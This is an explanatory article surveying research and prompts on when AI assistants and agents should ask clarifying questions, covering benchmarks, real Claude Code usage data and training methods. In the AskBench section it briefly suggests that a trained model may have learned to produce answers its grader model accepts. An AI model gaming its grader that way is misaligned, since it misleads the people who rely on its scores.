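A question is harmful if it delays help that the person clearly needs. Someone who writes that their father has crushing chest pain and is sweating needs to call an ambulance. His age, medicines and medical history may matter to the doctors, but none of them would change what the person should do first. The same applies when someone describes a drooping face, severe difficulty breathing, heavy bleeding or an overdose. Once the person has called for help, the model can ask about anything that affects what to do while they wait.

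Other cases, which might include a headache, are emergencies only if a certain detail is present, and HealthBench treats these as a separate group. The model should give the warning before the person replies, because people sometimes close the app, fall asleep or become too ill to type. It can put the advice and the question in the same message: "If this came on suddenly and is the worst headache you've ever had, call an ambulance now. If not, when did it start?"

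An instruction for a health assistant might put the rules in this order. It is untested, and doctors would need to add the warning signs for each complaint.

> If the message already suggests an emergency, tell the person to call the emergency number before you ask anything. If one more detail would make it an emergency, say what that detail is and what to do if it applies, then ask about it. Otherwise, ask one question at a time, and only about things that would change your advice, including what they have already taken or tried. In each message, tell them when to get help, in case they stop replying.

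## Letting an agent ask while it works

Questions are more disruptive when the model is an agent that works alone for many steps. A customer chatting with the print shop's assistant is already at the screen, but someone who has given an agent an afternoon's work may be in a meeting, and the work may stop until they reply. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *LHAW* that people lose trust in an agent that asks too many questions.

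Wrong guesses also do more harm, because later steps build on them. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a long question that starts from a game that "won an award" and was made by the studio Pathea Games. Two of the studio's games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means *Sandrock*. The next step is to find the game's predecessor and that predecessor's publisher. An agent that picks *Portia* will still find a publisher, so it has no sign of the mistake and bases every later search on it.

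An agent can often find a missing fact itself by opening a file, searching the web or running a program, so it has to decide when to stop looking and ask the user.

### Tools for asking

Anthropic's and OpenClaw's question tools, described earlier, pause the work until the user replies. Some agents have a second tool for messages that need no reply. The robot agent in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses one tool to ask which of two similar objects the user means, or whether it may touch something personal. It uses the other to say that a long job is starting or that something unexpected has happened. The robot looks around before it asks, can attach pictures of the objects it is choosing between, and remembers the answer for next time.

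A developer also has to choose when the agent may ask:

- **At the start.** The user is probably still there, and there is no work to redo. But the agent hasn't opened any files yet, so it may ask about things it could have found in them.
- **During the work.** The agent knows more and can ask a better question, but the user may have left.
- **While other work continues.** The coding tool Cursor lets its agent keep reading files, making edits and running commands until the answer arrives.

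*A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between agents and people, describes two ways for an agent to wait for a reply. The agent stays active for permissions and urgent questions. For anything less urgent, it saves its progress, shuts down and restarts when the reply comes, which avoids tying up a computer for hours.

The developer must also decide what happens if nobody replies. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on different devices, an agent can fetch old records while it waits for approval, but it can't take the action that needs approval. An expired question does not count as approval. This is a safer default than OpenClaw's, under which the agent goes ahead on its best judgement.

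### Removing facts from tasks

Pu and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, published the broadest test of agents' questions in February 2026. They made 285 incomplete tasks out of complete ones in four steps:

1. They chose tasks that leading models could complete, or at least get well into.
2. Gemini 3 Flash picked out the facts in each task that an agent would need. These could concern the goal, a constraint such as a spending limit, an input such as a file name, or the context, such as company jargon.
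3. It deleted one or two of them.
4. Agents tried the shortened task several times, and Pu and colleagues compared the results.

One task, for example, was to format a spreadsheet and colour the header cells sky blue. Deleting the colour leaves only an instruction to change the background colour of the header cells, and the agent can't find out which colour the user wants by searching.

The last step shows whether a missing fact matters in practice, which is hard to judge from the wording alone.

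| Class | What happened without the fact | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, and the results varied | 94 |
| Harmless | The agent reliably worked out what to do | 70 |

Pu and colleagues excluded tasks that still made sense after a detail was removed but had a different meaning. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a complete request for all users.

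The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs. Agents could question a simulated user who had the full instructions.

The table gives the percentage of incomplete tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first without the question tool and then with it. The figure in brackets is the percentage of attempts in which the model used the tool.

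| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 → 78 (73) | 32 → 39 (48) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 → 71 (73) | 29 → 35 (79) | 79 → 79 (11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 74 (97) | 34 → 40 (87) | 69 → 91 (81) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 72 (63) | 32 → 37 (18) | 69 → 73 (12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 → 65 (50) | 32 → 36 (32) | 73 → 72 (0) |

These ask rates are probably higher than usual, because the system prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to ask for it. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on SWE-Bench Pro. Every task was missing information, so the rates don't measure how often the models would ask questions when a request is complete.

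On MCP-Atlas, asking questions helped mostly when the missing fact was critical. It raised the share of critical tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved from 14% to 70%, but the share of divergent tasks only from 73% to 77%. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the complete MCP-Atlas tasks, 22 points above its 78%, but part of that gap is probably due to chance, so better questions might not close all of it. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, which would guarantee all three a perfect score on those attempts. In three new attempts, the models would probably have failed some of these tasks by chance. SWE-Bench Pro had a similar filter, and the models it covered scored between 88% and 96% on the complete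 tasks.

GPT-5.2's gain on SWE-Bench Pro may also be overstated. Without the question tool, it solved none of the 31 critical tasks and all of the others, as would happen if Pu and colleagues had sorted the tasks using GPT-5.2's own attempts. If they did, some of the 22 tasks it later solved may have needed only another try, rather than an answer from the user.

Real requests may be harder than the 285 published tasks, because those tasks all delete a fact, while people often write vague phrases such as "the file". In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, Pu and colleagues compared deleting a fact with replacing it with a vague phrase. The model solved 30% of tasks after a deletion but only 19% with a vague phrase. They suggest that a deletion leaves a noticeable gap, while a vague phrase makes a confident guess more likely.

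### Faults in the questions

Pu and colleagues had a language model check the questions for faults. The table shows the percentage of attempts containing each fault, among attempts that included at least one question.

| Model | Badly worded | About the wrong thing | Too many | Too few | Misread the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 39 | 15 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 46 | 22 | 25 | 22 |
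| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 47 | 38 | 21 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 36 | 12 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 35 | 8 | 31 | 8 |

The most common wording problem was packing several questions into one. It can't have done much harm here, because GPT-5.2's questions were almost always badly worded, yet it had one of the two largest gains on MCP-Atlas. The simulated user answered every part it could, but a busy person might answer the first part and overlook the rest.

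Asking too little looks more serious. Across the models, 26% of all attempts had too few questions, compared with 48% of failed attempts. Questions about the wrong thing appeared in 41% of all attempts and 58% of failed ones. Pu and colleagues see poor questions as a likely reason the models didn't recover fully. But the hardest tasks may cause both poor questions and failure, so fixing the questions might help less than these figures suggest.

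### Telling the agent how busy the user is

A developer can change how much an agent asks by describing the user to it. Pu and colleagues added one of three user descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt and ran the model 300 times on MCP-Atlas with each description. The last column shows the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed. Without the question tool, the average was 39%.

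| Description of the user | Questions | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed | 124 | 56.0% |
| None | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor, sitting and waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The first 124 questions raised the score by about 17 points. Removing the executive description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, and using the supervisor description instead added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from fairly few questions, and an agent whose user is really busy can skip many of the others.

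The descriptions also contained instructions. The supervisor's ended with "Do not guess". Under the executive's, the agent was to interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of knowing who the user is, so a developer should probably include both the instructions and a description of the user.

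### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of the LHAW tasks to measure how much an answer helps at different points in the work. Rather than letting the agent ask, they gave it the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the complete task normally takes. The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

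| Missing fact | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so an agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should ask by the first or second step. The benefit of learning a missing input, such as which database to use, declined more gradually, perhaps because the agent could partly work it out by exploring.

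Gulati and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that an answer after the halfway point can be worse than none. On MCP-Atlas, late scores in the table are at most 8 points below the "never given" column, and that figure comes from just 28 combinations of task and model. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none. Code is often easy to change, so a coding agent that realises late that it has misunderstood should still ask.

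Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier steps that did not appear in a run with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on wasted work, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those steps.

They then gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each for 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany to see when it asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In LHAW, the same models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts, respectively, on tasks from this benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that LHAW warned the models about missing information, though the mix of tasks also differed.

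### How instructions affect a coding agent

LHAW used one warning for every model. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, compared three wordings on 500 real software problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a brief summary that left out the details needed to fix the problem. The models then received either the full report or the summary, with one of these instructions:

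- **Neutral:** ask short, specific questions if anything is unclear, and go ahead if nothing is.
- **Moderate:** check for missing details before starting, and skip the questions only if you are absolutely sure that you have everything.
- **Strong:** your success depends on having every relevant detail, and even a minor ambiguity can matter.

Each cell below shows the ask rate on the summaries, then the ask rate on the full reports, both as percentages.

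| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Stronger wording made Llama ask about nearly everything, clear or not. It made DeepSeek ask less, and Qwen never asked. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, because the strong instruction raised its selectivity from 48 points to 79. This improvement is unusual, since most prompts covered earlier changed how readily a model asked but not how well it chose when to ask. The moderate wording worked better for Claude Sonnet 3.5, because the strong wording added only needless questions.

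The summaries were also easier to recognise as unclear than most unclear reports are. Real ones more often include code, error messages or a rambling account of the problem, which could make them look complete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so a model that read the code for ten turns and then asked would be counted as never asking.

In another experiment, the models had to ask questions about the summaries. Every model fixed more problems than it did from a summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. But Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask, about 75 instead of 65.

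The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions per problem as Qwen got from six. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, and some of their questions were about details they could have read in the code. DeepSeek also asked about technical matters that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know.

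The simulated user knew which files needed changing, and models sometimes asked for their names. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of problems when it had the file names and 38% when it didn't. Qwen fixed 52% with them and 55% without, and it often searched again for files the user had already named. The models chose when to ask for file names, so the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. But Qwen's repeated searches show that asking is of little use if the agent ignores the answer.

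### Searching when it should ask

An agent can also search too much for an answer before asking. Tao and colleagues' benchmark, DiscoBench, contains 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 unclear points in total. Each question is a chain like the one about Pathea Games. If the agent asks about an unclear point, a simulated user supplies a clue, such as the name of the award that *Sandrock* won.

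Tao and colleagues sorted what the agents did at 146 unclear points that all nine models reached. Agents that never asked were counted as making a "quick guess" if they made at most three searches, and as having "kept searching" if they made more. The table shows the percentage of the time that five of the models did each. The last row gives the average success rate across all nine.

| Model | Quick guess | Kept searching | Searched, then asked |
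|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 16 | 55 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19 | 32 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 27 | 31 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 24 | 53 | 23 |
| *Average success rate, nine models* | *56.5* | *51.9* | *93.4* |

Agents that searched and then asked nearly always resolved the ambiguity, while those that kept searching did slightly worse than those that guessed quickly. Tao and colleagues think that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several possible answers but doesn't ask the user which one they mean. More searching can't settle this, because the web can show that both games won awards but not which one the user means.

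The small difference between guessing quickly and continuing to search may exist only because agents search more when a point is hard. The advantage of asking is much larger and appeared in all nine models. It is partly due to the simulated user, who always had a clue that would settle the matter, while real users may remember less.

Agents noticed false details more easily than ambiguous ones. One question called the Netherlands the made-up "Land of Hajimi" instead of the "Land of Windmills". A search for that name finds nothing, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. An ambiguous description that fits two games gives no such sign, because every search succeeds.

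A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity and told the agent to ask when necessary raised average accuracy on whole questions from 28.6% to 33.7% across ten models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 41% to 53%, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 40% to 39% even though it asked nearly twice as many questions. Gemini scored 81% when the ambiguities were removed, so the prompt recovered less than a third of the accuracy Gemini had lost to ambiguity.

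### How often Claude Code asks in everyday use

Benchmarks use simulated users who are always available to answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

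New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops. Experienced users also let Claude act without their approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. The most common ones were:

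| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
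| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Vague requests accounted for only 13% of Claude's stops. Benchmarks that delete a fact from the opening message therefore leave out many of the questions that arise in real work, such as which of two workable designs the user prefers. The agent often could not have asked these questions at the start, because the options appeared only during the work.

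In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrected Claude. Claude probably should have asked in some of these cases, although users may have noticed some problems only by watching it work. Anthropic did not measure whether Claude's own questions were necessary or well timed, and warns that they may not have been. Product features, such as a mode for planning before any changes, could also have affected how often it asked.

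Most of these users were probably close by, since half of Claude's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who is watching can correct a wrong guess within a minute, so the agent can guess more often. If the user is away for an hour, a wrong guess can go uncorrected that whole time, so the timing of a question matters much more.

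### A procedure for the agent

Suppose the print shop's owner tells an agent, "Email last year's Christmas card customers about this year's offer", and goes out to make deliveries. The agent could work like this:

1. **Check the goal straight away.** If the agent can't tell what it is supposed to produce, it asks before the owner leaves. Here the goal is clear.
2. **Look before asking about anything else.** The order records list last year's customers. In the offers folder, the agent finds two drafts, one for 10% off and one for 15%.
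3. **Stop looking when the same options remain.** If a few more searches don't show which draft is final, further searching probably won't either. Only the owner knows.
4. **Ask about what would be costly to undo.** Nobody can take back 400 emails that promise the wrong discount, so the value-of-information rule favours a question. The choice of photo matters less.
5. **Put one decision in each question.** "Is this year's offer 10% or 15% off?" is easy to answer from a van. If the agent adds questions about the photo and the sending time, the owner may answer only one of them.
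6. **Do the work that doesn't depend on the reply.** The agent can prepare the address list and the layout, leaving the discount blank.
7. **Treat silence as a no.** If the owner doesn't reply, the agent saves the emails as drafts.
8. **Use the reply, then state the remaining assumptions.** The agent puts the chosen discount into every email and reports anything else it decided, such as leaving out customers who had unsubscribed.

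Looking first has some support from Ambig-SWE, and knowing when to stop looking has some from DiscoBench. The case for one decision per question is weaker, since GPT-5.2 did well in LHAW despite bundling. Nobody seems to have tested the steps together. As a prompt, they might read:

> If you can't tell what result the user wants, ask before you start. For any other missing detail, check the files and records first. If several options still fit after a few searches and a wrong choice would be hard to undo, ask the user. If it would be easy to undo, choose the usual option and note your choice. Ask about one decision at a time, and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Never treat a missing reply as permission. When you finish, list the assumptions you made, starting with the one that matters most.

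For an agent that works overnight, the prompt should also say which actions have to wait until morning.

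## Training a model to ask when instructions are not enough

In most of the experiments so far, instructions changed how often a model asked questions but did little to help it choose which requests to ask about. Training can improve that choice. This requires a model whose weights the developer can change, conversations to train on, and a way to tell good questions from bad ones. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and training methods differ mainly in how they meet it.

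### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect, like Su and Cardie, that models seldom ask because human raters reward guessing. Raters normally judge a reply before the conversation continues.

One proposal is *double-turn preferences*, in which the rater answers the model's clarifying question and reads its next response before judging. Several raters who interpret the same request differently judge the responses to it. The preferred response is the one that gets the largest number of raters the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer is preferred.

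Suppose four people ask, "How long is a football match?" Three mean association football, which lasts 90 minutes, and one means American football, which has 60 minutes of play.

| First reply | What happens next | People who get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes." | Nothing | 3 of 4 |
| "Do you mean a professional match?" | All four say yes, and the model answers "90 minutes" | 3 of 4 |
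| "Association or American football?" | Each names a sport and gets the answer for it | 4 of 4 |

If they judged only the first reply, three of the four would probably choose "90 minutes". With double-turn preferences, the question about the sport wins. The question about professional matches ties with the direct answer, which counts as a loss. If the four had asked how many players a team has on the field, the answer would be 11 in both sports, and even the question about the sport would lose. The method therefore favours clarifying questions that change the final answer, and nobody has to estimate probabilities.

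Zhang, Knox and Choi tried this on AmbigQA with simulated users. They first used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example replies, then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The table shows how well the models' answers matched what the different users wanted, from 0 to 100. Every model outside the first row asked a question every time.

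| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitate example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-turn ones by four to six points. However, Llama 2 also improved from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user had access to the right answer when it wrote its replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have included hints that a real user couldn't give.

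The method was also much better at choosing questions than at deciding when to ask. When Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choice agreed with the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. A separate model trained only to make that decision reached 59%.

### Earlier and broader training signals

Two other methods from 2024 used simulated conversations. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) combined everyday tasks with invented people and had GPT-4 write an ideal reply for each of 25,500 combinations. The ideal reply to a request for a pasta recipe, for instance, depends on whether the person is vegetarian. Mistral 7B, which was given no information about the person, held ten conversations for each combination, asking up to three questions in each of another model playing that person. For each combination, the method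 kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable and trained Mistral on it.

After the model had been trained for two rounds, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the original model wrote the final replies from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to use what the person said, not from asking better questions. Training on the questions alone made the model worse, because it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final replies.

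STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask. ACT, short for *action-based contrastive self-training*, does. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, gave the model pairs of replies to the same request, one a question and the other an answer, with a label in the data deciding which should win. During training, the model also writes its own reply:

- If it asks when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, its reply becomes the losing one.
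- If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply wins only if the final answer is good enough.

ACT needs little data. After training on 50 conversations from PACIFIC, the set of questions about company accounts, Zephyr 7B scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 after supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. With 250 conversations, the scores were 89.6 and 86.9. Leaving out the simulated continuation barely affected this choice, but the quality score for answers that followed a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. ACT improved the choice much less on AbgCoQA, the questions about short passages. With 250 conversations it scored 53.3, compared with about 47 for a model that never asked.

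*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies looking ahead to every kind of reply. The method simulates the next few turns after a reply, then rewards the reply for progress on the task and for engaging the user, with a penalty for length. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. This code scored higher under a reward for immediate helpfulness, but asking the user about the details first scored higher under a reward with a two-turn lookahead.

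Llama 3.1 8B trained this way solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems when working with a simulated user, compared with 12.5% for the same model with a prompt encouraging questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained model saved them 10.4% of their time compared with the model without this training, and 15.6% compared with the prompted one. This is better evidence than results from simulated users, but some participants complained about having to repeat information. The trained model also made suggestions and wrote differently, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from its questions.

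### Checking questions against a list

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) wanted a more exact signal than a good outcome some turns later. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns ordinary exam questions into conversations and gives each one a checklist. In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain, and refers to his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model sees only "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The checklist contains the four points missing from this version: his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

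Other tasks keep all the facts but add a confident false claim, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by making the body release more insulin. The checklist then contains the claims the model must correct before it answers.

Another model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user and decides how many points the model earns at each turn. The examples below are illustrative.

| What the model does | Points | Example |
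|---|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 | "He is having a heart attack." |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 | "Which hospital is he in?" |
| Asks about part of the list | +0.8 | "How old is he?" |
| Asks about the whole list | +1.0 | Asks about all four points in one message |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | +1.0 | The right diagnosis |
| Answers incorrectly on the last turn | −1.0 | A wrong diagnosis |
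| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 | "Does he take any medicines?" |

After training on the tasks with missing details, Qwen2.5-7B answered 62% of these questions correctly, up from 33%. It obtained everything on the checklist before answering in 68% of conversations, up from 21%. GPT-4.1, without this training, answered 50% correctly but obtained everything on the checklist in only 12% of conversations, so it presumably guessed well or didn't need every detail.

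Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations was much less successful. It raised the share of correct answers to 43% but cut the model's HealthBench score from 0.53 to 0.25, while training with rewards raised the score from 0.53 to 0.61. Imitating conversations that contain questions can therefore make a model's other replies worse, even on a benchmark that gives credit for asking.

Some of the results look too good. The version trained to correct false claims went from 65% to 99% on ordinary medical exam questions and from 31% to 78% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, beating GPT-4.1 on both. Practice in correcting false claims should not teach a 7-billion-parameter model that much medicine and physics. Qwen3-30B both supplied the training rewards and graded these exams, so the model may have learned to write answers that Qwen3-30B accepts.

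Zhao and colleagues compared three judges on 50 of the conversations with missing details. At least 96% of the time, the judges agreed on whether the final answer was right, but that check did not cover the exams. They agreed only 60% to 80% of the time when scoring the earlier turns, which supply much of the training reward.

### Rewarding the reply and the decision separately

CIGAsk, published in September 2026, is the method used to train the model that asked "Which period are you asking about?" in the tax-table example. Li and colleagues avoid writing checklists by using the right answer to each request and a label for whether the request is ambiguous, both of which their datasets already contain. The model is rewarded for how much the user's reply helped, whether it was right to ask or not to ask, and the word-overlap F1 score of its final answer.

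The first reward uses a frozen copy of the model, which stays the same throughout training. The copy estimates the probability of the right answer *y*\* twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

$$IG = \ln P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \ln P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without the reply})$$

The model receives a reward of 0.3 × *IG*, with *IG* limited to between −0.5 and 2. The information gain described earlier averages over replies the user might give, but *IG* uses one actual reply and one known answer, so a developer can calculate it only in training.

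The second reward depends on the label:

$$B = \begin{cases} +0.3 & \text{unclear request, the model asks} \\ -0.3 & \text{unclear request, the model does not ask} \\ -0.3 & \text{clear request, the model asks} \\ 0 & \text{clear request, the model does not ask} \end{cases}$$

In the tax-table example, suppose the frozen copy gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2 without the date and 0.8 with it. The reply's value is then 0.3 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) ≈ 0.42. A reply that only repeats the request leaves the probability at 0.2, so its value is 0.

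| What the model does | Answer | Reply | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers 73,260 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
| Asks for more context, then answers 131,028 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses 73,260 | 1 | – | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Guesses 131,028 | 0 | – | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A lucky guess gets a higher total reward than a useless question but a lower one than a useful question. These totals are simplified, because the method compares five attempts at the same request and puts the reply reward on a separate scale from the other two rewards.

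Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations. The fine-tuned model scored 0.581 on PACIFIC, better than any of the prompts they had tried, but it never asked a question. Reinforcement learning with the two rewards raised its score to 0.795. The model then asked a clarifying question for about 87% of unclear requests and 26% of clear ones, a selectivity of 61 points.

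That is far better than prompting achieved with the same model, but only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are unclear, so about three in five of the model's questions were about clear ones. With Gemma 2 9B, the same method led to a smaller share of needless questions, about one in six. That model asked about 81% of unclear requests and only 3% of clear ones, and still scored 0.774.

To find out what each reward contributed, Li and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen model without them. They also tried calculating the reply reward with the model in training instead of a frozen copy.

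| Version | F1 | F1 after asking | Ask rate, unclear | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the decision reward | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Without the reply reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Reply reward not from a frozen copy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |

The decision reward clearly makes the model ask. The reply reward seems to make its questions more useful, but it may also encourage some needless ones. The reply reward can reach 0.6, twice the penalty for asking about a clear request, so a needless question can still earn a net reward if the reply makes the right answer more likely. Consistent with this, the model asks about clear requests less often when trained without the reply reward.

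The smaller differences in F1 are less certain, because each version had only one training run. When Li and colleagues reduced the decision reward from 0.3 to 0.1, F1 fell to 0.702, below the 0.736 with no decision reward. If the reward helps, a small one should not be worse than none, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The drop in the ask rate on unclear requests, from 87% to 17%, is too large to attribute to chance.

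Comparisons with other methods need even more caution. Li and colleagues quote 0.681 for ACT and 0.726 for SGP, a method based on self-play, but those figures come from different base models. CIGAsk scored 0.709 when they trained it on ACT's base model and 0.774 on SGP's. The test procedures still differed, and the SGP figure came from an equal mix of clear and unclear requests. ACT was trained on only 250 conversations, while CIGAsk used about 15,000 examples. These results don't show which method a developer with a few hundred examples should choose.

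### Requests without a single right answer

CIGAsk and AskBench both need a correct answer to compare with, but many requests, such as one for a picture, don't have one. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a very detailed description of an image instead. They split it into separate details, hide some of them and rewrite the rest as a short request. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own. Its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovered:

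$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the hidden details recovered}}{\text{total weight of all the hidden details}}$$

The weights can reflect how much each detail matters. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, and the request leaves out the oak table (weight 0.9) and the pancakes (0.3). A model that asks only about the table scores 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, and one that asks only about the pancakes scores 0.25. In the paper's tests, though, giving every detail the same weight ranked the models in the same order.

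Some of the simulated users ran out of patience without warning, which gave the model an incentive to ask the most useful questions first. The researchers then tested the trained model, Qwen3-8B, with 76 people in 456 sessions. People using it matched a reference picture more closely than people using the untrained version, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is some of the best evidence that training with simulated users also helps real ones. But the participants could answer almost any question because they had a picture to match, whereas someone ordering an illustration may not have decided on details such as what a table looks like.

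In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for general requests. They found that more than half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked important information, yet the models they tested asked clarifying questions about fewer than 11% of those. To create training data, they took complete queries and removed details or blurred the goal. For example, they changed a request to summarize an article into five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications, to "Help me work on this article".

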